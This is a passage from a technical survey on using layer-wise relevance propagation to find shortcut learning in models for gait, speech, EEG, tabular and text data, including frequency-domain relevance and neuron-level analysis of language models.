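The relevances showed which measurement mattered at which moment. For one person, the most relevant part was the vertical force at about 90% of the stride, and for another it was the sideways force at about 10%. Most models highlighted similar features for the same person. The convolutional network's relevances varied little between a person's 20 walks, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) of 0.30, compared with 4.31 for a simple linear network.

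Horst and colleagues made these comparisons possible by rescaling every stride to 101 points. Each point then falls at roughly the same phase of walking in every recording, so researchers can average the maps or cluster them with SpRAy. An expert can also relate the highlighted points to movements, such as the ankle stretching before the foot leaves the ground.

The study gives much weaker evidence about whether the relevances are correct. The researchers added noise to random parts of the recordings and found that some models were more robust than others. They didn't report adding noise to the most relevant parts first, which would have tested the relevances.

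The maps also can't rule out a shortcut. Each person's 20 walks took place in one session, so a marker placed slightly too high on someone's knee could distort the measured angles the same way in every walk. If a model learned to recognise that distortion, relevance would fall on the knee just as consistently as it might for a genuine feature of the person's gait. Recording the same people in another session, with newly attached markers, would be a better test than inspecting more maps.

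### Sounds, brain signals and tables

Other signals lack the regular structure of a stride. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) created a shortcut in recordings of emotional speech by adding a cough at a random moment to every "happy" utterance. The AUC for recognising "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943. Because the coughs occur at different times, averaging or clustering the maps by time would not group them. But sound is easier to check than most signals, because anyone can play the highlighted second and hear the cough.

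Electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from electrodes on the scalp, has neither advantage. A highlighted tenth of a second on one electrode means little to most people, and even a specialist may not know whether it reflects brain activity, a tense jaw or a loose electrode. Researchers can align recordings to the moment when an experiment shows a picture or plays a sound, but recordings of someone resting or sleeping have no such reference point.

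One way to make a signal easier to interpret is to assign relevance to frequencies instead of moments. Suppose a recording has only two samples, $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, and the model's score is $x_1 - x_2 = 2$. The basic rule gives relevances of 3 and −1, as if the model needed a high value at one moment and a low one at the next. Now write the samples as

$$x_1 = a + b, \qquad x_2 = a - b,$$

where $a = 2$ is the steady level and $b = 1$ is the part that alternates. LRP can treat these equations as an extra layer in front of the network. It divides the first sample's relevance of 3 into 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. The second sample is 2 − 1, so its relevance of −1 becomes −2 for $a$ and +1 for $b$. In total, the steady level gets 0 and the alternating part gets 2. This is right, because the score is equal to $2b$.

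A longer recording contains many frequencies, but the inverse Fourier transform that combines them is still a weighted sum with fixed weights, so the ordinary LRP rules apply. Kauffmann and colleagues used the same idea for their defect detector, and it could be just as useful for finding electrical interference. If one clinic's recordings contain a 50-hertz hum from the power supply, a map over time may spread the hum's relevance thinly across the whole recording, while a map over frequencies would have a spike at 50 hertz.

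Showing relevance by frequency doesn't help with every signal. The map no longer shows when something happened, and a single cough or blink would be spread over many frequencies. Calculating the frequencies separately for short sections of the signal keeps some of the timing but makes the frequencies less precise. The person reading the map also has to know that 50 hertz is suspicious.

Relevances are much easier to compare across examples in tables, because every row has the same columns. A column's name often explains what it contains, so high relevance on a patient number is an obvious warning of a shortcut. Relevances are just as easy to compare in forecasting models that always receive the same variables at the same delays. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) averages the absolute relevance of each input over many samples to estimate how strongly a forecast depends on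 it. But correlated columns are still a problem in tables, because changing one alone can produce a combination of values that no real patient could have. Many models for tables are also collections of decision trees, which have no layers for LRP to propagate relevance through.

| Data | Can a person recognise the feature? | Do the maps line up? | How to test a suspected shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
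| Photographs | Usually | Roughly, after shrinking | Remove or add the object |
| Text | Single words, but not relations between them | No | Rewrite the sentence and keep its meaning |
| Gait | With expert knowledge | Yes, after rescaling each stride | Record another session |
| Speech | Often, by listening | Rarely | Remove or add the sound |
| EEG | Rarely | Only with a known reference point | Filter out a frequency or use other equipment |
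| Tables | Usually, from the column name | Yes | Change the value, along with related columns |

### Adapting the search for shortcuts

Several steps of the search for shortcuts need little change for text or signals because they don't require anyone to look at a relevance map. Developers can measure accuracy for each group and run audits such as G-AUDIT on any kind of data, as long as someone has recorded the possible confounders. They can also compare relevances for two classes, or replace the trained weights with random ones, for any type of input.

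Clustering requires a description of the same length for every example. For text, Arras, Horn and colleagues offer one in the form of a summary vector, which adds up the word vectors $x_t$ of a document, weighted by the relevance $R_t$ of each word:

$$d = \sum_t R_t\,x_t.$$

Two reviews of very different lengths then have summaries of equal length, so SpRAy could cluster them. Reviews that a model classified by a website's name should fall into a separate cluster from those it classified by words of praise. However, the sum ignores word order, so it would not reveal a shortcut such as relying on words that two sentences share.

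Relevances in the hidden layers may be more useful for such shortcuts. *CRANE* (2026) looks for neurons in language models that matter for one language, and sums each neuron's relevance over all the tokens in a text. This gives one number per neuron for a text of any length, much like the channel relevances of an image.

To work out what a neuron responds to, Achtibat and colleagues collect the sentences that activate it most strongly and use AttnLRP to highlight the words responsible. In Phi-1.5, a small language model, they examined the prediction that ice bears live in the "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons responded to sentences about cold. After they switched it off and strongly activated a neuron for sweets, the model wrote that ice bears live in the candy store. This shows that the sweets neuron can steer the output, but because they altered both neurons at once, it is weaker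 evidence of how much the original prediction depended on the cold neuron.

Interventions need the most adaptation, because each kind of data requires its own realistic edit. For signals, making new recordings may be easier than altering old ones. A developer who suspects that a model recognises a clinic's EEG equipment could record the same people on two machines.

Some correction methods transfer from images to text and signals more easily than others. Ravuru and Srivastava applied deep feature reweighting to a model that detects toxic comments, using their true-or-false patterns as group labels. They matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy that the method achieves with hand-made labels. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC work on hidden activations, so they could in principle remove a direction from a language model too. ISNet is harder to transfer because a sentence or an EEG recording usually has no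 background to mask.
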